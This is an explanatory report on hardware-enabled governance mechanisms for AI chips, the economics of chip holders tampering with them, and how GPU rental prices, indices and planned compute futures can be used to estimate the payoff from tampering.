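# Rental prices of AI accelerators as a measure of what tampering with a governed chip is worth

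## Governed chips, tampering and the value of computing time

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The leading designer is the American company Nvidia, whose accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. The most relevant here are the H100 and H200, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the newer B200 and B300, from its Blackwell generation. Some researchers and legislators want such chips to have built-in mechanisms that limit their use, set conditions on it or report it. A chip might need a current licence to run, for example, or report its location. An accelerator with such a mechanism is a governed chip. Its holder may want to defeat the mechanism, so discussions of whether a mechanism is secure enough often compare the cost of defeating it with the value of the computing the holder would gain. The obvious measure of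 that value is the market price of renting an accelerator for an hour. This measure is convenient, but it relies on assumptions that do not always hold.

A single accelerator is of little use to a developer of the most advanced models. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, report that the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the previous decade, and they give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses to train a model. The chips have to exchange data at high speed during training, so developers install them together in clusters. This dependence on hardware attracts regulators, because chips are easier to regulate than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and send abroad. A chip is a physical object that only one holder can have at a time, and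 a handful of companies design and make the advanced ones. High-end AI chips for data centres were also less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would affect few other chips.

Cloud companies quote rental prices for accelerators by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one accelerator for one hour. A thousand chips running for a day supply 24,000 GPU-hours, and one chip running continuously for a year supplies 8,760. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that these companies' billing systems already record the chip-hours each customer uses and the type of chip. The type matters because a Blackwell chip does more work in an hour than a Hopper chip.

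### Four things a governed chip might do

An operating licence is a cryptographic key that permits a set amount of computing. The chip counts its work against this allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the holder gets a new key from the manufacturer or a regulator. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares this to the product licences that unlock proprietary software.

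A location check measures how long messages take to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a key that no other chip holds, and the delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them. In the example from CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), one measurement can be enough to confirm that a chip is not in China. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area further.

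A limit on connection leaves each chip's performance unchanged but restricts how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Designers could fix the group of chips in advance, or they could have chips identify one another and enforce a cap that a regulator can raise or lower. Both designs are meant to prevent very large training runs without affecting smaller jobs.

Metering does not reduce the computing available to the holder. The chip counts its own activity, such as operations or clock cycles, and signs the count so that an outsider can trust it. A regulator could then check whether a training run had crossed a legal threshold, such as the 10^25 operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Ansari observes that regulators currently depend on developers' self-reported figures.

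### Deployment and law as of December 2026

Hardware licences are already sold commercially. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. But in December 2024 CNAS wrote that no widely deployed technical solution could stop an unauthorised holder from using an AI chip after export. In April 2026 Ansari placed on-chip metering in the category "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The H100 does contain counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to withstand an owner who wants to falsify them. Ansari repeats an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

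Location checks have gone furthest. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States to use a tool named Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export-control agency. It covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as the single training cluster in O'Gara and colleagues' example. The software uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy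 of such checks at about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building. Nvidia's description of the tool covers reporting and does not mention switching a chip off.

No US statute yet requires any of the four functions, though one may soon. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of detecting whether exported AI chips have been diverted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia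 has not confirmed his account. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the plan needed. As of 4 December Congress had not passed this year's defence bill, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

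Even then, the Act might not produce governed chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Under that version, a "chip security mechanism" can be a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure, and periodic on-site audits qualify. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If it chose audits, no chip would need to change. Stronger functions that would stop a chip or cap a cluster remain proposals, and the debate relies on estimates partly because nobody has been able to observe what attackers would pay to defeat them at scale.

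### Tampering and what it costs

A freed chip is a governed chip whose mechanism someone has defeated, so that it runs without the limit. The chip's own holder is the most likely to do this. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly meant protecting users from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker and has physical possession of the hardware. CNAS acknowledged in 2024 that commercial versions of the relevant technology are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

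O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three kinds of measures against tampering with a chip. Tamper-proof measures put a successful attack beyond the "capabilities and budget of any relevant threat actor". Tamper-resistant measures raise the cost of a successful attack "beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all relevant ones". Tamper-evident measures let an inspector detect tampering quickly and cheaply, but do not prevent it.

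Tamper-proof and tamper-resistant are both defined relative to attackers' budgets, so the same casing might be tamper-proof if the only relevant attackers are small cloud companies and merely tamper-resistant if they include a government. Predicting what an attacker will do requires knowing the potential gain as well as the budget. A rich company has no commercial reason to spend $50 million on freeing chips that would earn it $10 million, while a poor one that stands to gain a lot may find a backer.

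How much the attacker minds being caught also matters. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, distinguishes three adversarial settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. Tamper-evidence deters only attackers who fear discovery, and only if someone inspects the chips. CNAS says it may be a sufficient standard where occasional physical inspections are possible. Ansari argues that it is the right standard for governing AI hardware generally, on the model of international nuclear inspections. Tamper-evidence does nothing against an open adversary, so the chip's security then depends entirely on how difficult the attack is.

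The usual comparison puts these considerations into money. Call what the attacker gains from freeing a chip, before subtracting the cost of the attack, the payoff. Call the cost of freeing chips the break cost, and split it into a fixed part, which the attacker pays once to develop a working attack, and a part that recurs with every chip. If the payoff is *v* per chip, the fixed part is *F*, the recurring part is *c* and the attacker has *n* chips, tampering pays when

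*n* × *v* > *F* + *n* × *c*, or equivalently *v* > *c* + *F*/*n*.

The break cost per chip depends heavily on *n*. In an invented example, the fixed part is $5 million and the recurring part is $1,000 a chip. The break cost is then $51,000 a chip for a holder of 100 chips and $1,500 a chip for a holder of 10,000. If the payoff is $20,000 a chip, the attack makes money only for holders of at least 264 chips. At 100,000 chips, the fixed part adds only $50 a chip. A mechanism that is expensive to study but cheap to defeat on each further chip therefore gives little protection against the largest holders, whom rules on frontier training are meant to bind.

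The break cost also changes over time. O'Gara and colleagues note that some of the equipment for attacking hardware is becoming cheaper and more widely available. Manufacturers can raise the break cost per chip by repairing weaknesses in each new generation, so that attackers have to start again, and by varying the design within a generation, so that one attack works on only a fraction of the chips. Both measures reduce the number of chips over which an attacker can spread the fixed part of the cost.

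The inequality does not include the penalties for getting caught. In the minimal and covert settings, an attacker risks fines, prosecution or the loss of future supplies, and an analyst can add the expected loss to the break cost. In the open setting there is no such loss to add.

### The rental price as a first measure of the payoff

Security engineers have to estimate the break cost, but the payoff can be estimated from rental prices, which have three practical advantages. They are at least partly public, since many providers post their rates. They are in dollars, like the break cost, so the inequality can compare the two directly. They also allow comparison between chips, because the difference between the rates for an H100 and a B200 reflects what customers will pay for the extra performance.

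The rental price of an equivalent chip caps the gain from each hour of computing that tampering frees. Suppose a company holds a governed chip that will not run, and it could rent an equivalent chip for $2 an hour. If it frees its own chip and uses it, it saves $2 in rent for every hour of use, and it has no reason to pay more than that for the same computing. If it rents the chip out instead, customers who can get the same service elsewhere for $2 will not pay it more. Multiplying the hourly gain by the hours the chip will run, and allowing for running costs and the delay in receiving the money, gives the payoff per chip.

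That argument needs five assumptions:

- The price is known. In practice the same chip rents at different rates at the same moment, depending on the seller and on how long the customer commits.
- The price can be projected over the chip's life. The attacker pays the fixed cost at the start and collects the gain over years, and rental rates have moved a long way in both directions since 2023.
- A freed chip is equal to a rented one. The rental customer also gets electricity, cooling, networking and maintenance, all of which the holder of a freed chip has to provide.
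- The attacker could rent instead. For a buyer whom export controls shut out of the market, the posted rate is not an available alternative, and it no longer caps what freed computing is worth.
- Price equals value. A customer may get far more from an hour of computing than the rent, and the rent leaves out any harm that the computing does to other people, which is usually the reason for the rule on the chip.

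## Which price counts as the price of a GPU-hour

The same model of accelerator rents at very different hourly rates on the same day. Carmen Li runs Silicon Data, which sells price indices for GPUs. In August 2026 she said that two firms could pay very different prices for identical capacity and that neither could tell which had the better deal, according to 财联社's *AI算力开启金融化时代* (2026). Li has a commercial interest in this claim, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, takes a similar view. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market in which buyers and sellers mostly agree prices in private and pricing "can vary dramatically across providers, regions, and contract structures".

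Rental prices for the same chip vary partly because its owner cannot save an idle hour and sell it later. Owners therefore accept a lower rate from a customer who commits to paying for every hour of a year, or from one who agrees to give the chip back at short notice. Customers who want neither obligation pay more. The rate also depends on the seller and the other equipment that comes with the chip.

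### Spot, on-demand and contract rentals

*The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April 2026 by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, divides rentals into three groups by length. The shortest last less than three months and include spot and on-demand rentals. The middle group lasts from three months to about three years, and the longest last four or five years.

A spot customer rents capacity that the provider may take back at short notice. *SPOTLIGHT* (Lai, An and colleagues, 2026) puts the notice at 30 to 120 seconds, depending on the provider. Spot capacity therefore suits work that survives interruption. Lai and colleagues trained an image-generating model on four reliable H100s and up to eight spot H100s. They updated the model only on the reliable chips, because that step needs fast, stable links between chips. The spot chips generated sample images, a job that splits into independent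 pieces.

Spot is usually the cheapest rate on a provider's price list, but it can rise steeply when capacity is scarce. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a spot B200. The B200 index that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* averages prices across many providers, and it was $3.68 an hour in April.

An on-demand customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time, which suits small or irregular users. *AquiLLM* (Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of running an AI assistant for an astronomy research group on one rented H100. At a specialist provider's rates, the assistant would cost about $1,440 to $2,520 a month if it ran around the clock, and $350 to $620 if it ran only in business hours. A customer with a year's commitment could not make this saving.

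On-demand providers set a fixed rate and seldom change it, but the share of their chips that customers are renting changes from day to day. A provider cuts its rate when too many chips are idle, and raises it when every chip is rented and it expects demand to hold at a higher rate. Its posted prices therefore stay flat for long stretches, with sudden jumps or drops in between. SemiAnalysis concludes that the share of chips in use is a better short-term indicator of demand for on-demand rentals than the price is.

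A provider can also keep posting a rate when it has nothing left to rent. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out in February, March and April 2026, so a new customer could not rent one at the posted rate. Existing on-demand customers kept their chips despite price increases because they doubted they could get them back.

Longer contracts make up most of the rental market by value. Buyer and seller negotiate the rate privately, and the buyer typically pays about a quarter of the total in advance. Smaller AI laboratories and companies built around AI products mostly sign for one to three years. One-year contracts also attract both customers outside the AI laboratories and large buyers who have run short of capacity elsewhere, so SemiAnalysis considers them the most sensitive indicator of a tightening market. In April 2026, the middle half of the one-year H100 rates it surveyed ran from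 $2.10 to $2.70 per GPU-hour.

Contract rates are lower than on-demand rates partly because a contract removes the seller's risk of idle hours. In January 2026, the last month before on-demand H100s sold out, SemiAnalysis put the on-demand range at $2.20 to $3.00 an hour and the one-year contract range at $1.50 to $2.05. At the midpoints of those ranges, an on-demand seller had to keep a chip rented about 68% of the time to earn as much as under a contract.

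AI laboratories dominate the four-to-five-year deals, renting whole clusters. A typical deal covers 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300-generation GPUs. The laboratory often helps design the cluster, including its storage and networking, and usually runs its own software on bare machines. The neocloud can borrow against the promised income, sometimes with a hyperscaler guaranteeing the deal. These deals have no posted hourly rate, so SemiAnalysis calculates one from the terms of each deal. Because the laboratories choose different equipment, two such rates may not be for the same product.

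### What an H100 cost in 2026

The figures below are all prices for one hour of one H100. They come from different months, but rates varied much more between kinds of rental than from month to month during the year.

| Kind of price | Date | Dollars per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, middle half of survey | April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| Spot, from three hyperscalers' listed rates | 9 June 2026 | 2.87 | Lai and colleagues |
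| Without risk of withdrawal, from the same three hyperscalers | 9 June 2026 | 10.08 | Lai and colleagues |
| On-demand, RunPod (specialist provider) | September 2026 | 1.99–3.49 | Boscoe and colleagues |
| On-demand, Amazon, one-eighth of a server | September 2026 | 6.88 | Boscoe and colleagues |
| On-demand, Microsoft Azure, single GPU | September 2026 | 6.98 | Boscoe and colleagues |

The June figures are based on the listed rates of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Lai and colleagues call the $10.08 capacity "reserved", but they also describe such chips as "stable on-demand GPUs", and the rate is far above what customers pay under a one-year contract. The spot rate is 71.5% below $10.08. The gap between $10.08 in June and just under $7 in September may reflect differences in the machines and regions chosen as well as changes in price over those months, so neither number is a reliable average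 for hyperscalers.

Hyperscalers charge more partly because they bundle more with the chip. Boscoe and colleagues ran their assistant on a machine with one H100, 20 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. Azure's single-GPU machine has about twice as many processors and twice as much memory. Amazon rents H100s only in servers of eight, at $55.04 an hour. The $6.88 in the table is one-eighth of that, but a customer who needs one chip has to pay for all eight. None of these rates covers storage, networking or the customer's own engineers.

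RunPod's range has a similar problem at the other end of the market, because it covers both the PCIe version of the H100, a card that fits a standard server slot, and the faster SXM module. An analyst who uses the lowest listed H100 rate may be valuing a slower version than the one in an attacker's data centre.

The $10.08 rate is about five times the $1.99 rate, so the choice between them can determine whether a mechanism looks secure. In the earlier invented example of a $5 million attack, a payoff of $20,000 per chip made tampering profitable only for holders of at least 264 chips. If an analyst picks a rate five times as high and the payoff rises in proportion, 51 chips are enough.

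Even among neoclouds, measures of the price differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two from mid-October. An index of completed rentals of the SXM version was $2.74 on 16 October. The provisional median of advertised on-demand rates for that week was $3.53, or 29% higher, based on 36 listings from 34 providers. The article warns against comparing the two directly, because the data and time windows differ. The difference in methods could also produce a gap by itself. The transaction index gives more weight to larger rentals, while a median of listings counts a small provider's offer as heavily as a big one's, whether or not anyone accepts it. Completed rentals are the better evidence for a payoff estimate, because an attacker's payoff depends on what renters actually pay.

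### How the indices are built

Every month SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers about contract rates. It publishes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which leaves out the cheapest and most expensive quarters of the answers. It then checks the results against transaction data and deals it has helped arrange. The survey's main advantage is that it gives rates for a stated contract length in the part of the market where most of the money changes hands.

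Outsiders cannot check the private rates in the SemiAnalysis survey, and the providers who answer it gain if customers come to believe that rates are high. SemiAnalysis also sells price data and brings buyers and sellers together. Only the one-year H100 series is free, while rates for other chips and contract lengths go to paying clients. The range is also wide, with its top 29% above its bottom in April 2026.

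For its composite index, SemiAnalysis collects prices every hour from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and companies that pass rental orders on to providers. It reduces each provider's prices to one figure, then averages those figures, giving hyperscalers more weight. It rejects a price that jumps implausibly far in one step, and if a source misses an hour, it carries the last price forward for a limited time. For the H100 alone, it also blends in the contract survey.

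The composite can stay stable while the market moves sharply. Between January and March 2026, the H100 composite went from $2.82 to $2.80, while the middle of the one-year contract range rose by about a third, from about $1.78 to $2.35. This was one of the sharpest movements of the year. The composite also makes chips harder to compare. The H100 series includes contract rates and the B200 series does not, so part of the difference between them may reflect the method rather than the value customers place on a faster chip.

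Silicon Data's daily indices for the H100 and B200 leave out the hyperscalers and measure neoclouds' hourly on-demand rates, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. This excludes the bundled hyperscaler machines that push up other averages, but also long contracts. SemiAnalysis, a competitor, argues that posted on-demand rates often change only after contract rates have moved, and that nobody can be sure customers pay them. The objection about delay applies to any on-demand index, however well its compiler gathers the data, but the objection about what customers pay is weaker where the compiler uses completed rentals.

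Intercontinental Exchange, a large exchange operator, has announced GPU futures with Ornn, another index company, as Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026) notes. Chmiel's *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (2026) reports that the exchanges preparing contracts have chosen different benchmarks. Two futures markets could therefore settle at different prices for the same chip on the same day. As with Silicon Data's figure, an analyst who uses Ornn's in a payoff estimate has to check which sellers it includes, how long their customers commit, and whether the prices are offers or completed deals.

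Andrawes Bahou, chief executive of Compute Desk, a start-up that also plans to publish indices, told the CFTC that indices based on on-demand and short-term rentals are likely to be manipulated. He argued that moving the price costs little because the samples are small and trading is thin. His warning appears in 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the *Financial Times* and The Information. In the same report, Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, says that related companies could trade with one another to create an impression of demand.

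Compute Desk would profit if regulators agreed with it. *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the company raised the money in November 2026 to build price indices, trading tools and technology for delivering actual computing time under futures contracts. Still, the article mentions no competing index of Piskorski's, and the CFTC had raised the danger of manipulation before either of them commented. Delivery would help reduce that danger. If the holder of a contract can demand real GPU-hours, the contract's price cannot stray far from what those hours cost. But the parties would first have to agree on a standard GPU-hour, including the region, networking and cluster size.

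### Futures and the price of later hours

All of these measures describe what a rental costs now, but for an attacker who will use or rent out a freed chip for years, the price of later hours matters at least as much. A futures market would supply those later prices, because a futures contract fixes a price today for a trade that the parties will settle later.

CME Group, which runs several of the largest US futures exchanges, plans one futures contract on Silicon Data's H100 index and one on its B200 index. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets each contract at 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running for an average month. Traders could choose among contracts for 36 consecutive months. The contracts settle in cash, so the seller does not deliver any computing time. If a buyer agrees to $2.74 an hour and the contract settles at $3.00, the seller pays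 the buyer the 26-cent difference for each of the 730 hours, or $189.80.

CME meant to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026. On 19 August the CFTC asked for public comment on such futures. It was concerned about private pricing, dominant sellers and the lack of a standard product. The CFTC's guidance warns that a cash-settled contract is much less useful if the settlement price is unreliable. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, questioned the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product.

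In September the regulator extended its review to 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). The request for comment drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026). On 4 November CME agreed to a further 60-day extension, on condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract in the meantime. 金融界 reports that the extension could be longer and that trading will start in early 2027 at the earliest. In December 2026 the US has no CME price for an H100-hour in 2028, so an analyst has to estimate one.

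The difference could be large. A chip running for 36 months supplies 26,280 GPU-hours. If the rate stayed at $2.74, those hours would sell for about $72,000 before any costs. If futures prices fell steadily from the same $2.74 in the first month to half that in the last, the hours would sell for about $54,000.

Contracts of different lengths already carry some of this information. Let *p*₁ be the hourly rate for a one-year contract and *p*₃ the rate for a three-year contract on the same chip, both starting today. Ignoring interest, the average rate that the two imply for the second and third years is

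(3 × *p*₃ − *p*₁) / 2.

If a hypothetical one-year contract costs $2.40 per GPU-hour and a three-year contract costs $2.10, the implied average rate for the second and third years is $1.95. This holds only if the contracts are otherwise alike. Larger orders and bigger advance payments can also lower a long-term rate, and an analyst who overlooks them will mistake a discount for an expected fall in prices.

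Futures prices would also have limits. Owners of large GPU fleets have reason to sell futures to secure their income, and if they outnumber buyers, futures will trade below the price most people expect. Trading in contracts three years away may be thin. CME's contracts would also settle on neoclouds' on-demand rates, so even an accurate forecast would not cover the contract rates that large customers pay. A futures price would still be better than assuming that today's rate will last. Storage ties present and future oil prices together, because traders can buy oil when it is cheap and sell it later. GPU-hours can't be stored, so today's price is a weak guide to the price in two years.

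### Matching the price to the attacker

The right price depends on what the attacker would otherwise have paid, or on what its customers will pay.

For an attacker that plans to run a large fleet for years, the payoff should be measured at long-contract prices. Its alternative to freeing 10,000 chips is to rent 10,000 chips, and nobody rents that many by the hour. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 Hopper GPUs in early 2026, half the providers it asked were sold out. The contract should be about as long as the attacker expects to use the chips. The public one-year H100 series is a reasonable start, but four-to-five-year deals, if their terms are known, are a closer match for a developer of the most advanced models. Using Azure's on-demand rate of $6.98 instead of the spring's contract rates would roughly triple the estimated payoff.

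An attacker that resells computing by the hour earns what short-term customers pay. The on-demand rate fits if the attacker can promise uninterrupted use; otherwise the spot rate is closer. The estimate should start from the prices of completed rentals where available, and count only the hours the attacker is likely to sell. At $2.74 an hour, a chip rented 60% of the time earns an average of $1.64 per hour over the year. A reseller with thousands of chips may earn even less per chip, because it has to cut its rate to find customers for all of them.

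On-demand prices are also a suitable measure for a holder that wants the freed chips for its own occasional use, such as a few weeks of experiments. By using them, the holder avoids paying the higher hourly rate, but only for the hours it would otherwise have rented.

All three estimates may be too low in a shortage. When providers have nothing to rent at their posted rates, a holder may be willing to spend more than these estimates on an attack that frees its own chips, because it cannot rent the same computing at those rates.

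## How rental rates fell from 2023 to 2025 and rose in 2026

The rent on an H100 fell for about two years after the shortage of 2023. It reached its lowest point in October 2025, then rose by more than a third in five months. Rents on newer chips have risen faster. To estimate what tampering is worth, an analyst has to project these rates over the freed chip's life, but forecasters wrongly expected high rates to last in 2023 and rates to keep falling in 2025.

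A trend has to be measured within a single price series. Comparing an on-demand rate from 2023 with a contract rate from 2025 would show a steep fall even if neither kind of price had changed.

### The shortage of 2023

The H100 arrived in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI start-ups competed to rent it. Eugene Cheah recalls in *$2 H100s*, a 2024 retrospective, that rates began at about $4.70 an hour and later passed $8. Cheah co-founded Featherless.AI, which runs open models for customers, so he was writing as someone in the market, but his account is not a systematic record.

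Hyperscalers' list prices were similar or higher. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) puts Google's rate in mid-2023 at about $11 and Amazon's at about $7.50. The Amazon figure is doubtful. Amazon cut its rate by 44% in June 2025 and now charges $6.88 on demand. If the rate has not changed since the cut, it was about $12.29 before.

In the second half of 2023, customers who signed for a year paid far less than the $6.62 an hour that SemiAnalysis's composite index averaged. The middle half of the one-year rates in its survey ran from $2.65 to $3.30 an hour. Cheah, however, recalls providers pressing customers to commit for three to five years at more than $4 an hour and to pay at least half in advance. The two accounts may describe different customers. Cheah writes about start-ups that accepted poor terms to get to the front of the queue, and the survey's published range leaves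 out the highest quarter of reported rates.

### The fall to October 2025

The SemiAnalysis series are the longest available for the H100. All the figures in this table are in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | One-year contract, middle half of survey | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 3.91 |
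| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.80 |

The midpoint of the contract range fell from about $2.98 in late 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, two years later. The annual rate of change is

(1.70 / 2.98)^(1/2) − 1 ≈ −24%.

By the same calculation, the composite fell by just over a third a year. The contract rate also fell more slowly over time. It dropped 30% between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, then 13% over the next eight months, or about 19% a year.

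Cheah estimated a steeper fall of at least 40% a year, especially for small clusters. His evidence mixes different kinds of rental. Desperate customers paid the rate of more than $8 during the shortage. His figure for early 2024, $2.85 across several providers, is close to SemiAnalysis's one-year contract rate for the same months. The $1 to $2 he reports for August 2024 came from auctions of blocks of time lasting days or weeks. The popular summary, that the H100's rental rate went from $8 to $2 in a year, implies a 75% fall, three times the annual rate in the contract series. Anyone who projected rents to keep falling at that pace would conclude that a freed chip earns almost nothing after its first year or two.

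New supply caused much of the fall. Many H100s ordered in 2023 arrived at least six months late, after the rush for them had passed. Some buyers no longer needed the capacity they had reserved and often paid for, so they resold it through marketplaces at whatever rate would attract renters. Meanwhile, the largest developers were building their own clusters and needed less from cloud companies.

Demand from smaller developers weakened at the same time. In 2023 many start-ups planned to train models from scratch, which took at least 16 servers of eight H100s. Companies such as Meta then released capable models that anyone could download, and most of these start-ups switched to adapting them, which usually takes a single server. Cheah estimated in 2024 that more than 50 clusters of 16 or more servers existed, but that fewer than 50 teams in the world would want one for training at any one time.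 Customers who only wanted to run models could use cheaper chips, including some from Nvidia.

By 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, a hundred or more GPU cloud providers were competing for mostly the same customers. The providers had many idle chips and wanted to earn what they could from them before the next generation arrived.

In June 2025, Amazon cut its on-demand rates by 44% for the H100, 25% for the H200 and 33% for the older A100, according to AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025). Amazon attributed the cuts to savings from its own growth, though the same announcement called GPUs scarce. Competition more likely explains the size of the H100 cut, since specialist providers were already charging around $3.

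The cut probably lowered the composite, which gives hyperscalers extra weight. The composite fell 16% between the second quarter of 2025 and July, while the midpoint of the contract range fell only 5%. One large seller's list price change can therefore look like a market-wide movement. Microsoft left its list price unchanged. IntuitionLabs found that Microsoft's rate for a single H100 dates from March 2024, so a series built on Microsoft's prices would show neither the fall nor the rise that followed.

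### The rise in 2026

The one-year H100 contract rate rose 38%, from its low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most of the increase came after the new year. SemiAnalysis reports that the rate passed $2 in late January and rose a further 15% to 20% by the second half of February. By April the midpoint was $2.40, slightly above its level in the second quarter of 2024, and more than half of the fall since late 2023 had reversed. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the hourly rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

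The B200 rose faster, from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later on Ornn's index, an increase of 114%, according to Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist. Its premium over the H200 had shrunk to $0.28 an hour in November 2025, when a lot of new supply reached the market, but had grown to $1.80 by the end of those six weeks. SemiAnalysis's composite for the B200 was only $3.68 in April, so the price level depends heavily on the index.

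Ornn's B200 price peaked at $6.11 on 30 May and then slipped. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) reports that in June traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted it would return to that peak. Silicon Data's figures suggest that the dip did not last, since its B200 spot rents were 28% higher in November than in May, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

Rental rates for older chips rose by different amounts in 2026. Ornn data that the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published in October show increases since the start of the year of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The H100 has the longest public price record, but its price would have been a poor guide to the others that year.

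Several providers also raised their list prices for the H100. Between August and October 2026, RunPod's rate for the SXM version on its Secure Cloud service rose from $3.29 to $3.99, and Amazon's US rate for prepaid blocks of time rose from $5.19 to $5.97. Nebius, another neocloud, raised its on-demand rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. CoreWeave kept its rate at $6.16.

### Why rates rose

SemiAnalysis attributes the 2026 rise in rental rates mainly to demand for inference, which means running models. The main source of this demand was agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps and often work in groups. Each step uses computing power, so one request to an agent can take far more of it than a question to a chatbot. SemiAnalysis dates the change to December 2025, when it thinks agents began to work well. Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to more than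 $25 billion in about three months. Image and video generators and freely downloadable models also added to demand.

The timing fits, since contract rates began their steep rise in January. Tunguz claims more specifically that every major model release since September 2025 preceded or coincided with a jump in the B200's price. This is weaker evidence, because developers release models so often that most jumps would fall near a release by chance. Tunguz also accepts that supply shocks matter.

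Rising memory prices restricted the supply of new servers. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the added cost of memory, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters because the expected return had become too low. The rent on an H100 installed in 2023 rises in these conditions because fewer new chips compete with it, even though it costs no more to run.

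In April 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. AI laboratories were renewing their contracts for old H100 and H200 clusters, so those chips did not return to the market either. Neoclouds that saw rates rising then tried to secure more hardware before it became more expensive, which pushed up the cost of servers again.

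These explanations overlap, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. Their relative size matters for projecting rents, because some of these pressures may be temporary. Server prices can fall once memory makers expand production, and advance bookings end with their contracts, but a lasting increase in the use of agents would keep rents high for longer.

### Prices at the end of 2026

The table brings together the main 2026 readings for each chip. Rows from different sources do not form a trend.

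| Date | Chip | Kind of price | Dollars per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | H100 | One-year contract, midpoint | 2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | Ornn index | 2.31 | Tunguz |
| April 2026 | B200 | Ornn index | 4.95 | Tunguz |
| 30 May 2026 | B200 | Ornn index, peak | 6.11 | TechNews |
| 10 October 2026 | H100 | On-demand list price, Lambda, server of eight | 3.99 | IntuitionLabs |
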